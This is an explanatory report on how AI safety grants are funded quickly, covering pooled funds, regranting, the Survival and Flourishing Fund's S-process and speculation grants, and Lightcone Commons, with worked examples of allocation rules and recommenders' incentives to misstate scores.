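# Regranting, speculation grants and pooled funds for fast AI safety grantmaking

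## What slows AI safety grants, and which funds were built to go faster

Philanthropic AI safety grants support people and organisations trying to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. They pay for technical research, policy work and the training of new researchers. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gives more than all the other specialist funders combined. The founders of several smaller funds wanted to pay people sooner than a foundation of that size can.

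These funds use three main arrangements. In a pooled fund, many donors contribute money and a small group of managers allocates it. In regranting, a donor or fund gives a budget to one person, a regrantor, who chooses grants alone, subject to a light check. In a speculation grant, which is specific to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one person approves the grant before a funding round, and it is evaluated in that round afterwards. People in the field disagree about whether such funds paid for good work that would otherwise have been delayed or gone unfunded, or mainly for weaker work. Much of that disagreement is about what happens between an application and a payment.

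### From application to payment

The first step is finding a project. At Coefficient Giving, the large foundation, staff usually do this. Its *Grantmaking Process* describes an investigator who spots a candidate, has a first conversation and writes a short note to see whether senior colleagues are interested. Open calls for proposals are the exception. Smaller funds more often take applications from anyone. EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, argues that open applications turn up projects nobody would have thought to ask for.

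The funder then has to evaluate the project. Helen Toner wrote in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that Open Philanthropy's investigators started by asking what the grantee could do at different levels of funding, when the money had to arrive, who else might pay, and what could go wrong. Much of the answer depends on the people involved. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* says that most projects within a fund's scope fail on personal factors or on the fit between person and project. An investigator who has never met the applicant needs calls and references to assess these. A regrantor who has worked with the applicant for two years may already know, so regranting saves most of its time at this stage.

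The investigator also checks whether a grant could do harm. ARM Fund's *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund* (2023) says the fund's managers screen for work that speeds up AI progress and work that makes a dangerous system look safe. Of all the checks, this one is the riskiest to rush. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* argues that when evaluators are scarce, a funder who investigates everything properly will miss some great opportunities, but it makes an exception for projects with a large possible downside. Conflicts of interest need checking too, because the field is so small that funders, advisers and applicants are often colleagues or friends. The same essay treats such conflicts as unavoidable for anyone trying to do the most good.

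Legal review and the transfer itself come last. Coefficient's main company generally doesn't pay grants directly. It recommends them to outside partners, some of which hold its money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity where the donor gives up ownership of the money but can still suggest where it goes. The charity has the final say, but Coefficient Giving reports that over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants went through. In 2024, the median wait from formal approval to payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and for individuals, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities elsewhere.

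Another obstacle is that many of the smallest applicants are not charities. Most donor-advised funds pay only established charities, so an independent researcher or a three-month-old project needs a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers the grant on their behalf. Manifund, a grant platform, advertises itself partly on acting as sponsor, getting the agreement signed and wiring the money. The blogger Scott Alexander paid out the first round of a small-grants programme by hand in 2021, concluded that "sending money is terrible" and had Manifund pay out later rounds.

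### Why a small grant costs so much staff time

The investigation is the longest step. Coefficient says it typically takes one to three months, or four to six for a complex or multi-year grant. Senior approval often adds only a week or two. An ordinary American nonprofit can expect to wait roughly two to four months from the start of the investigation until it receives the money.

In an earlier version of the same page, Open Philanthropy said an investigation could take a week or less if the grant was small, the project urgent or the organisation familiar. Certain senior staff also have a pool of money for "discretionary" grants outside the standard approval process. In a 2017 update to her post, Toner described a rule that let programme officers do up to a tenth of their grantmaking without persuading senior staff, subject to some basic checks. That is close to a regranting budget inside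 the foundation. But Open Philanthropy told applicants to one of its programmes that it generally could not process a grant in under five business days, however urgent.

A large foundation can't make hundreds of small grants without spending many staff hours, because every grant needs a first call, a write-up, references, a harm check, an agreement and a transfer, whether it is for $20,000 or $2 million. Toner notes that larger grants do get more investigation. Even so, the hours grow far more slowly than the size of the grant.

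Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, gives a figure that shows the pressure. A new grantmaker there would likely move more than $30 million in the first year. Over some 1,800 working hours that is about $17,000 an hour. At that pace a $2 million grant can take up three weeks of one person's time, and a $20,000 grant has to be finished in about 70 minutes. No one can read a proposal, talk to a stranger and check for harm in 70 minutes, so the rational thing for a busy grantmaker is to leave small grants alone. EA Funds makes the same point from the other side: a first $25,000 is often what decides whether a pilot runs at all, and many institutional funders don't serve that size. (EA Funds was raising money for a small-grants fund when it wrote this.)

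How much care a project gets therefore depends on who reviews it. Charity Entrepreneurship (2022) pointed out that a funder with $5 million a year can justify enormous effort on vetting, while one with $500 million may see a $5 million project as a small investment. Small grants can be both fast and careful if people with small budgets and plenty of context handle them. Coefficient seems to have accepted some of this. In September 2026 it handed its career grants programme to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that had begun making small grants in bulk, and funded it to run the programme.

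It is less certain than the recruitment post suggests that a shortage of staff time holds the money back. Muehlhauser wrote that without one more hire, those millions usually sit in an account for another year. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that staffing had been the bottleneck, but he added that his team was surprised by how few excellent, ready-to-fund projects it found when it looked for what it was missing. If that holds generally, a faster fund would soon run out of good projects to support.

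A commenter under Muehlhauser's post, who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), said that SFF takes on part-time advisers who look into applicants for a month or two and move millions of dollars on common-sense grounds. The commenter argued that either this works, in which case Coefficient could do it too, or grantmaking is hard and SFF is doing harm. Muehlhauser replied that good organisations can stay short of money for several reasons. Some want a wider mix of funders. Some are waiting in Coefficient's queue, or were funded recently and nobody has had time to look at them again. Others could use more money well, but not well enough to clear "our ROI bar". He also said that he knew things about a few of SFF's grantees that made him doubtful, without saying which. His reply doesn't resolve the commenter's dilemma, because a queue is a reason to have faster funds, but a grant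 falling below the bar is not obviously one.

### Paying out more, or accepting less

A funder's bar is the lowest expected value per dollar at which it will still make a grant. A fund can grow by working through its backlog of applications or by lowering its bar, and the growth looks the same to outsiders either way.

Suppose a fund makes ten grants of $100,000 in one year, averaging 5 units of good per dollar, and funds only projects worth at least 3. The next year it makes ten equally good grants and ten more of the same size. The managers may have hired help and reached ten waiting projects worth 4 units per dollar. Or there may have been no queue, and they funded ten projects worth 1 unit per dollar that they would have rejected the year before. Either way, the annual report would show twenty grants totaling $2 million. The average value would also fall either way, to 4.5 or to 3, so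 a lower average doesn't show that the fund lowered its bar. Outsiders would need to know the value of the ten added grants to tell which happened, and funds rarely publish anything that would let them estimate it.

A grant's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, so even a good additional grant may achieve little if another funder was about to make it. Toner describes one modest test, which is to offer only part of the sum and see whether other funders provide the rest. The quantity of interest is useful throughput, the money paid per year to projects that are worth funding and would otherwise have been funded later or not at all. It rises by $1 million in the first version of the example, provided nobody else would have paid in time, and doesn't rise in the second.

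### The funds

The Long-Term Future Fund was the oldest of the fast funds. It began in 2017 at the Centre for Effective Altruism as a pooled fund that took donations of any size. A small team of managers chose the grants, which typically ranged from $10,000 to $150,000. It closed in August 2026, and EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place.

Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund since 2019, and Dustin Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient, joined him for the main round of 2026. Part-time advisers called recommenders value the applicants, and a procedure called the S-process combines their valuations into one set of grants. The average grant in 2025 was about $390,000. About 40 people can also approve speculation grants between rounds. Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026, uses a closely related procedure for a wider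 group of donors and aims to hold a round every month.

In 2022, the FTX Future Fund gave regrantors their own budgets, using money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund ended when the exchange collapsed that November. Manifund adopted this model in 2023, with budgets supplied by outside donors. Each regrantor decides alone which grants to make, and the reasoning appears on a public page. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 regrants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 each.

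The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) is a pooled fund that JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, has run largely alone since September 2023. Its donors give between $100,000 and $10 million a year, according to draft notes by Manifold Markets (2025). The fund has no application form, so Zhang approaches people or they approach him. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* reports that it has raised more than $30 million and made more than 150 grants, with $4.6 million going to 46 projects through Manifund, an average of $100,000 each. Zhang also makes investments and loans, such as $400,000 lent to the research lab Ink & Switch, and approves speculation grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Schmidt Sciences' profile *JueYan Zhang*. AISTOF publishes no list of its grants, so there is little evidence for judging its work.

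The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) came out of the Long-Term Future Fund in December 2023, for donors who wanted to support only AI work. Its team makes the grant decisions, and an advisory board reviews past ones. The ARM Fund has announced no grants of its own. Its team made all the example grants in *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI* earlier, at the Long-Term Future Fund. These range from $12,321 for a four-month research visit to $231,608 for two years of surveys. The ARM Fund now funds only projects that its team finds, and it put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, hosts the ARM Fund, according to Every.org's page *AI Risk Mitigation Fund*, and the ARM Fund has listed Habryka on its team.

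Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares the funders' sizes as of 1 November 2026. Manifund is one of the funders listed, and it describes many of the numbers as best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B | Public grant lists; staff member's post for 2026 |
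| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $64M | Its own totals; 2026 is the main round only |
| AISTOF | about $15M (estimate) | unknown | $40M | Manifund's estimate; private communications for 2026 |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 projects | $8M (estimate) | Its own data; 2026 extrapolated from ten months |
| Long-Term Future Fund and successor | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | EA Funds' database; money left at closure for 2026 |
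| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $45M | Its own forecast for the first round |
| BlueDot Impact | close to $0 | 17, counted as 0 | $11M (estimate) | Its own running totals, extrapolated |

The rows overlap. AISTOF sent $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025, and most of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money was to go out through Lightcone Commons. Coefficient's figure is also less reliable because it is the sum of the public grant lists of two of its funds, which leave out some very large grants.

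The four fast funds active in 2025 together gave about $57 million, a seventh of Coefficient's total. But even without AISTOF, whose count is unpublished, they supported about as many grants and projects as Coefficient did. Coefficient's average grant was around $1.8 million, compared with $58,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund and $41,000 per project on Manifund.

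## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, finds people to evaluate them and publishes recommendations, and a few wealthy donors pay for the grants. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that the mathematician Andrew Critch co-founded. That money had come from Jaan Tallinn. Critch set up SFF with Tallinn's support and co-developed the S-process. Oliver Habryka, who later launched Lightcone Commons, also worked on the S-process.

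Tallinn has been the main funder ever since, but others have joined for particular rounds. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb joined in late 2021 (Larks, 2021, *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until August 23rd*). The Future of Life Institute joined in late 2023, and Dustin Moskovitz in 2026.

The totals below come from SFF's own pages, mostly *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2025 figure is from *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. All totals count money by the year of the round, not by the date of payment.

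| Year | Estimate beforehand | Total announced | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1–2M | $2.0M | One, in the last quarter |
| 2020 | $3.3–4.5M | $5.4M | $1.8M and $3.6M |
| 2021 | $17–22M | $19.4M | $9.8M and $9.6M |
| 2022 | $13–18M | $18.1M | $8.1M and $10M |
| 2023 | $19–31M | $42.3M | $21M and $21.3M |
| 2024 | $6–19M | $24.0M | $19.9M, plus $4.1M for a special round on AI hardware |
| 2025 | $10–20M | $34.9M | One |
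| 2026 | $14–28M | $63.6M | Main round only |

That makes about $210 million. The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme. Lightcone Infrastructure ran it with about five evaluators, and Tallinn was its primary funder, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. About $9.7 million of the 2025 total was in matching pledges, which pay out only if other donors give too.

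The total has exceeded the top of the estimate every year since 2023. The funders settle the final amounts after they see the recommendations, so the higher totals alone don't show whether the funders lowered their standards. Most of the money goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share that year at about $29 million, or 86%, with biosecurity second at $2.5 million.

### From application to recommendation

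Organisations apply through an online form and need charity status or a fiscal sponsor, unless they are companies. In practice they also need a speculation grant, since more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026).

The recommenders change from round to round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists those who agreed to publish their names, including the blogger Scott Alexander and Benjamin Todd. Another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, has served four times and described his first round, in late 2021, in detail. For that round, Tallinn picked candidates he thought would do the job well, then chose among them partly by rules of thumb (he wanted a range of outlooks and a mix of experienced and new recommenders) and partly at random. Six people allocated $9.6 million.

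Recommenders start by skimming the applications and declaring conflicts of interest. Someone with a conflict can answer questions about an organisation but can't fund it. Mowshowitz had to recuse himself from Lightcone Infrastructure's application and believed this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. He also thought conflicts matter less here than one would expect, because any other recommender can still fund the organisation.

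Then comes the scoring. For each organisation they evaluate, recommenders draw a marginal value function, a curve that says how much good each further dollar would do. In 2021 three numbers fixed the curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends in between. With no bend it is a straight line, and after an organisation has received *x* dollars the next one is worth

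*v* × (1 − *x*/*m*),

where *v* is the value of the first dollar and *m* the last useful amount. If the first dollar is worth 10 and the organisation could use up to $400,000, the next dollar after $100,000 is worth 7.5. Recommenders in 2021 also scored an imaginary organisation called "hold", which stood for keeping the money for a later round.

Recommenders then meet to debate their scores. The software shows where the scores differ most, and the recommenders vote on what to discuss. They revise their curves until the end of the last meeting. In 2021 this took four long meetings, plus private conversations and calls with applicants. Even so, Mowshowitz wrote that some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants with remarkably little to back up the decision. Usually only one recommender had investigated an organisation, and that person had not spent many hours on it.

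The funder also draws a curve for each recommender, based on how much he trusts that person with further money. In the 2021 round, the most trusted recommender directed about twice as much as the least trusted. The funder's trust mattered far more in 2025. SFF split its twelve recommenders that year into a main group of six and two groups of three, one to look for work on freedom and the other for work on fairness. It expected each of the smaller groups to recommend $2–4 million, but the freedom group recommended $14 million and the fairness group $1.8 million.

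The funder can also depart from the recommenders' result. In late 2023, Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while the round was still running. The recommenders' figure for the group came to $223,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023).

### The allocation rule

The software turns these curves into grants by having the recommenders take turns until the money runs out. On each turn, it gives $1,000 from one recommender's share to the organisation with the highest marginal value on that recommender's curves, given everything the organisation has already received from anyone. With several funders, or a funder who trusts some recommenders more than others, each $1,000 first goes to the recommender whose next dollar the funder values most.

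The rule uses only the order in which each recommender ranks their own options, and does not compare scores between recommenders. If one recommender multiplied every score by ten, the result would be the same.

In a simplified example, two recommenders, Ruth and Sam, each have $80,000 to allocate among three organisations. Every dollar to an organisation is equally valuable until it has what it needs and worthless after that.

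| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount it can use | $100,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Ruth's value per dollar | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Sam's value per dollar | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| **Result if both score honestly** | $100,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Result if they averaged their scores | $100,000 | $60,000 | $0 |

Ruth and Sam each start by giving Alder $50,000, which fully funds it. Ruth gives her last $30,000 to Birch, and Sam gives his to Cedar. Cedar gets $30,000 although Ruth thinks it worthless. If they pooled the money and ranked the organisations by average score, Birch would score 4 and Cedar 3.5, and Cedar would get nothing.

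SFF intends this, saying that the process generally favours projects "that at least one Recommender is excited to fund" and that its grants don't represent the group's average opinion. The reason for such a rule is that the best projects may look odd to most people. The drawback is that Ruth's opinion of Cedar has no effect unless she can talk Sam out of funding it. Mowshowitz complained that the process hardly distinguished between a recommender who found a project unimpressive and one who found it harmful. He proposed letting recommenders enter negative scores that everyone could see.

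In 2025, SFF's groups recommended very different amounts for many organizations. The freedom group recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the main group $46,000 and the fairness group nothing. All $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation came from the fairness group. A group may recommend nothing for an organization it rates highly. In the example, if Ruth had enough money to fill Alder before Sam's first turn, Sam would give Alder nothing despite thinking it the best of the three.

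In 2025 SFF added a small counterweight, an artificial recommender called the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves were the average of everyone's. It directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the money, and favoured organisations that most recommenders liked but few put first. For instance, it supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 for the research organisation FAR AI.

Recommenders can also object in public. Under the 2021 rules, SFF would still make a grant that anyone disagreed with, but would leave it off the public list. The recommenders unanimously gave up this power, because not using it would have looked like an endorsement. By late 2023 SFF was marking each grant with one asterisk for every recommender who wanted to disown it, though no grant received any that time. The 2025 list has two asterisks beside Ovelle Bio, a company recommended for $667,000.

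### When honest scoring pays

A recommender loses nothing by scoring a project honestly if nobody else would fund it. Scoring Cedar lower than he believed it deserved would send Sam's own money to something he liked less, and exaggerating its score would take his money away from projects he prefers.

Problems arise when several people want the same project. Suppose Ruth knows that Sam loves Alder, so she scores it at 7 instead of 10. Alder now ranks below Birch on her list, and she fills Birch first, with $60,000. By then Sam has put $60,000 into Alder. Each has $20,000 left and gives it to Alder, which reaches its full $100,000. By lowering her score for Alder, Ruth has got another $30,000 for Birch, and Cedar gets nothing.

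If Sam has the same idea and scores Alder at 6, he fills Cedar while Ruth fills Birch. Only $40,000 is left for Alder, which both of them put first.

Understating a project's value therefore helps a recommender when another is sure to fund it, but backfires when too many recommenders count on that. It is especially tempting for someone who thinks a colleague's favourite is harmful. If Ruth believed Cedar would do damage, she could understate Alder's value so that Sam would spend more of his money on Alder and less on Cedar. Mowshowitz recognised this temptation in 2021, when recommenders could see the likely result in advance and work out how changing their scores would affect it. He thought everyone nonetheless played fair. Part of the reason was surely that they wanted to come back, since Tallinn could cut the share of anyone who went too far and needn't invite them again. In *Introducing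 Lightcone Commons* (2026), Mowshowitz still holds that honest play works well enough, and that it would be obvious if anyone gamed the system.

That defence depends on a small group of people who know each other and read each other's notes. Mowshowitz also suggested changing the rule so that the fund first pays for any organisation that most recommenders would fund if they controlled all the money. That would defeat Ruth's trick, because with the whole $160,000 to spend she would fund Alder in full even at a score of 7, so Alder would be paid for before anyone took a turn.

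Sharing costs also makes it harder to say what anyone's money achieved, because each donor partly funds other people's next choices. If Ruth dropped out, Sam would put his $80,000 into Alder and have nothing left for Cedar. Her $80,000 therefore adds $20,000 to Alder, $30,000 to Birch and $30,000 to Cedar, even though she thinks Cedar is worthless.

Applicants have an incentive to ask for more than they need. On a straight-line curve, if an organisation can use $200,000 and has received $100,000, the next dollar is valued at half as much as the first. If it persuades a recommender that it could use $400,000, that next dollar is valued at three-quarters of the first, and the organisation has a much better chance of getting the $200,000 it needed. Mowshowitz concluded that applicants should ask for a lot and have a believable story about how they would spend it. Recommenders can bend the curve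 to correct for this, but he didn't think they came close to doing so fully.

### Too much money in 2021, and too little in 2026

A weak project is more likely to be funded when there is more money relative to the number of good projects. In 2021 Mowshowitz thought SFF had too much money. Any one of the six recommenders, given the whole sum, would have returned a substantial part of it. They came close to spending it all only by combining everything that at least one of them thought worthwhile. An applicant mostly had to convince one recommender that the project was better than nothing. Larks, encouraging people to apply to the same round, mentioned its "relatively high acceptance rate".

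That is fairly strong evidence that the bar was low, since it comes from someone who was setting it. But it is about only one round, in a year when SFF gave less than a third of what it gave in 2026.

By 2026 Mowshowitz had reversed his view. He wrote in July that the opportunities were much better and that he would gladly have seen his choices get vastly more than the round would have available, though he was judging his own picks. Recommenders had over 200 applications to consider, far more than they could keep track of.

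SFF had planned to distribute $20–40 million that year. The main round was to have the same structure as in 2025: six recommenders with $10–20 million, and freedom and fairness tracks with three recommenders and $2–4 million each. Every recommender could evaluate any eligible application. Three themed rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, would each have their own recommenders and $2–4 million. SFF said it hoped these themed rounds would reach kinds of work that its earlier rounds had rarely supported.

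The main round, which SFF had expected to announce in September, came to $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its estimate. The published grants add up to about $34 million from Tallinn, including some matching pledges, and $29 million from Moskovitz. Most of the excess over the estimate therefore came from Moskovitz joining as a funder. The two jointly funded about 70 of the roughly 115 grants, and Tallinn funded the rest alone. SFF expected the themed rounds' recommendations by the end of November, and as of mid-November it had announced only the main round.

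Moskovitz's and Tallinn's shares of a grant could be very uneven. Lightcone Infrastructure was to receive about $3 million from Moskovitz and $671,000 from Tallinn, while Oath Technologies was to receive $243,000 from Moskovitz and $2.7 million from Tallinn. The two men may have trusted different recommenders, which would explain such gaps, but SFF's list doesn't give the reasons.

It is harder to say how much of Moskovitz's $29 million was additional. If he would otherwise have given it through Coefficient Giving that year, the round changed who chose the grants more than how much the field received. But if Coefficient lacked the staff to spend it, as Muehlhauser's account of its bottleneck suggests, the round funded projects that would otherwise have had to wait.

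### Lightcone Commons

Habryka had come to think that SFF's management was holding the S-process back. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he said he was proud of the process but called SFF "risk averse and opinionated" about which grants it allowed. He wanted a system that other donors could use without building a foundation first.

The new platform opened in July 2026 to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year, as Habryka announced in the launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Funders can join or leave at any time until they lock in their decisions, and then have two months to pay. Anyone who doesn't pay can't take part again. Funders can choose projects themselves, which Habryka thinks takes about 50 hours, or spend about ten hours working out which advisers, called evaluators, to trust. A funder who brings a trusted evaluator might need only two or three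 hours.

The platform takes a 3% fee and evaluators receive 2% of the money that follows their advice, so a $100,000 grant costs the funder $105,000, though large funders pay less. An evaluator who directs $5 million would earn $100,000. This should attract good people to a job that takes at least 40 to 50 hours at the start and 20 to 30 in each later round. But evaluators earn nothing by advising a funder to keep the money. The main protection is that funders can read the evaluators' reasoning and stop following their advice.

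Each funder and evaluator submits a ranked list of priorities, and those who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one party has $3 million to give and wants an organisation to get up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and wants it to get up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the larger party pays $75,000 and the smaller pays $25,000. The smaller party then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, which brings its total to $75,000, the same as the larger party's.

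The smaller party has the same temptation as Ruth. It could leave the organisation off its list, let the larger party pay the full $100,000, and send $50,000 privately after the round. The organisation would still get $150,000, and the smaller party would save $25,000. By default, every funder and evaluator can see everyone else's order, and when one funder changes an allocation, the others can respond. This makes it easier to notice when a funder has left out an organisation it favours, at least while the group is small.

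Habryka dropped several parts of the older process:

- An application no longer needs a speculation grant to get the same consideration as others. Funders can still give selected people, whom the platform calls direct grantors, a budget for urgent grants between rounds.
- Evaluators don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, and can stay within the areas they know.
- There are no special tracks or themed rounds.
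- Matching pledges no longer improve a project's score automatically. A commenter who had used one at SFF welcomed this, because many of the outside donors would have given anyway.

Nobody can block another funder's grant either, although Habryka can refuse to handle the payment. One strong supporter is therefore enough to get a grant made here too. Fewer discussions are compulsory, so others have less chance to change that person's mind.

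Lightcone Commons' first evaluators came largely from the same circle as SFF's. Habryka, Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had all been SFF recommenders. Caleb Parikh, another evaluator, headed two of the funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund. Lightcone Commons had more donors than SFF from the start, but it isn't clear that its evaluators' judgments were much more varied.

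| Funder | Tentative commitment to the first round |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if others gave $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5M, rising to $10M over the first year if the round went well |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $3M and at least $2M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2M |
| ARM Fund | about $2M |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |

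These total just over $24 million, and Habryka expected the round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. He planned a round every three months, with the second due around 23 January 2027, and hoped to move to monthly rounds after that.

Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026 and recommendations were due around 23 October. As of 1 November, Manifund's comparison of funders still listed only the forecast of $45 million, well above Habryka's first estimate. Lightcone Commons does not seem to have published a list of the grants by early December.

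## How speculation grants pay before a funding round ends

An SFF round takes six to eight months from launch to recommendations. An organisation that runs out of money in March can't wait for a decision in September. Critch and Habryka designed speculation grants for such cases, so that one person, called a speculator, can approve money before the round ends.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began the programme in 2022 with about 20 volunteer speculators, who had a combined budget of about $4 million, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025 it had about 40 speculators and $20 million, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, so the average budget had grown from about $200,000 to $500,000. The $20 million is the total the speculators could approve before running out, not their annual spending. All of it comes from Jaan Tallinn. He or an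 SFF adviser chooses the speculators, some of whom stay anonymous. The public list includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher David Krueger and Zvi Mowshowitz.

No committee reviews which grants are made. When SFF published its first 24 speculation grants, worth about $1.7 million, it warned that they reflected individual judgment and might not fit the fund's long-term vision. The grants included $100,000 for Roman Yampolskiy's cybersecurity lab at the University of Louisville and $30,000 for a maths circle in Oregon.

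Applicants use the same form to request a speculation grant and funding from the round. SFF tells them, "To get money faster, you have to provide more information, not less." A speculator can approve a request within a week of receiving it but has no deadline for answering. Some wait until after the round's application deadline to see who else has applied.

### The deduction rule

Suppose an organisation receives a speculation grant of *Y*, and the next round recommends *Z* for it. The round then pays

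max(0, *Z* − *Y*),

which means the difference if the recommendation is larger, and nothing otherwise. The organisation's total is the larger of *Y* and *Z*.

| Speculation grant | Round's recommendation | Round then pays | Organisation's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| $50,000 | $30,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| $50,000 | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |

The organisation can hire someone in April knowing that it will keep the $50,000 whatever the recommenders decide in September, although SFF notes that a bad verdict could hurt the organisation's reputation. Tallinn doesn't pay twice for the same work. In the first row he spends $200,000, the same as he would have without the speculation grant, and the organisation gets a quarter of it months earlier. The programme costs him extra only when a speculator gives more than the recommenders think right. SFF doesn't deduct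 that excess from later rounds.

The excess looks small. In 2024, $3.99 million of the $19 million that recommenders allocated had already gone out as speculation grants, and speculators had paid another $0.85 million above the recommendations, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2025 the corresponding figures were $6.15 million and $0.59 million. So the recommenders endorsed 82% of the early money in the first year and 91% in the second. (Speculators had approved a further $0.93 million in 2025 that organisations had not yet received when the round ended, mostly because it had become part of a matching pledge.)

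These percentages probably make the speculators look better than they were. In each year, the gaps at seven organisations on the published list add up to the whole excess. The round recommended some funding for every organisation on those lists, so the totals seem to leave out any speculation grants to organisations for which it recommended nothing, which would be the speculators' clearest misses.

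More than half of the 2024 excess came from a lab at the Australian National University that had received $480,000 early but a recommendation of only $32,000 in the round. The small recommendation doesn't necessarily mean the recommenders disliked the lab, because SFF counts money already paid as part of what they allocate. If a recommender allocates $50,000 to an organisation that has already received a $50,000 speculation grant, the organisation gets no new money. Recommenders who want their allocation to make a difference therefore have a reason to direct it elsewhere.

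SFF's recommendations for the same organisation can vary widely from year to year, as they did for the training programme MATS. By late 2023, speculators had given MATS $885,000, and SFF's recommenders recommended only $48,000. A year later, when MATS had received a speculation grant of only $55,000, the next recommenders recommended $639,000. The difference seems more likely to be due to the change of recommenders and the much smaller amount of early money than to any improvement in MATS.

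### How a speculator's budget grows or shrinks

A speculator's budget is an entry in an SFF spreadsheet, and speculators never receive the money. When a speculator approves a grant, SFF subtracts the amount from their budget and records an "impact future", which the next round turns into an addition to the budget. SFF calls this settlement, and says that the procedure isn't binding and may change.

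SFF first calculates what the grant was worth, using the recommenders' marginal value functions. It measures this in "first dollars", where the most valuable dollar that Tallinn gives in the round counts as $1 and every other dollar counts as less. A $50,000 grant can therefore be worth at most $50,000 in first dollars. The calculation leaves out the other funders and the option of keeping money for later.

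Tallinn then chooses a settlement budget, the total to be shared among all the speculators whose grants are up for judgment. He can also let the S-process choose it. Each grant returns

*v* × *B* / *V*,

where *v* is the grant's value in first dollars, *V* is the total value of all the speculation grants under judgment, and *B* is the settlement budget.

In SFF's example, a speculator named Alice has $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute. The grant is worth $33,000 in first dollars, based on the recommenders' curves. Tallinn sets the settlement budget at three times the total value of the grants, so *B*/*V* is 3 and Alice gets back $99,000. Her new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

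The example leaves out that Tallinn chooses the size of the pot and the speculators divide it, so Alice's return depends on more than her own grant. Suppose a second speculator, Ben, also starts with $200,000 and approves $50,000, and Tallinn sets the pot at $100,000.

| | Alice | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Budget before | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Grant | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Value in first dollars | $33,000 | $11,000 |
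| Share of the total value | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Returned from the pot | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Budget after | $225,000 | $175,000 |

If Ben had chosen as well as Alice, each would have got $50,000 back. Because speculators compete with each other for budget, Alice would have ended with $200,000 instead of $225,000, even though her own grant was just as good.

When the pot equals the total that speculators granted, as it does here, a speculator's budget grows only if their grants are worth more per dollar than the average value per dollar of all speculation grants. In the example, that average is 44 cents, while Alice's grant was worth 66 cents per dollar and Ben's was worth 22. A speculator who approves only good projects can still lose budget if the others approve better ones.

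The advantage also compounds. If Alice and Ben each spent their whole budget every round and kept choosing as well as before, Alice would hold 75% of their joint $400,000 after one round, 90% after two and 96% after three. Real budgets should diverge more slowly, since recommenders change and each additional dollar to an organisation is worth less. Critch and Habryka intended good speculators to end up with more money.

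The programme expands whenever Tallinn sets the pot above what the speculators granted, and SFF also doubled the number of speculators, so the growth from $4 million to $20 million isn't evidence that they have chosen well.

### Guessing what the recommenders will like

The value of an impact future depends little on what the grant eventually achieves. The recommenders judge the grant some months after it is made, when a two-year research project has barely started, and nobody revises their verdict later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says in its general FAQ, updated in March 2026, that it generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant. So a speculator who wants a bigger budget should predict what the next recommenders will think.

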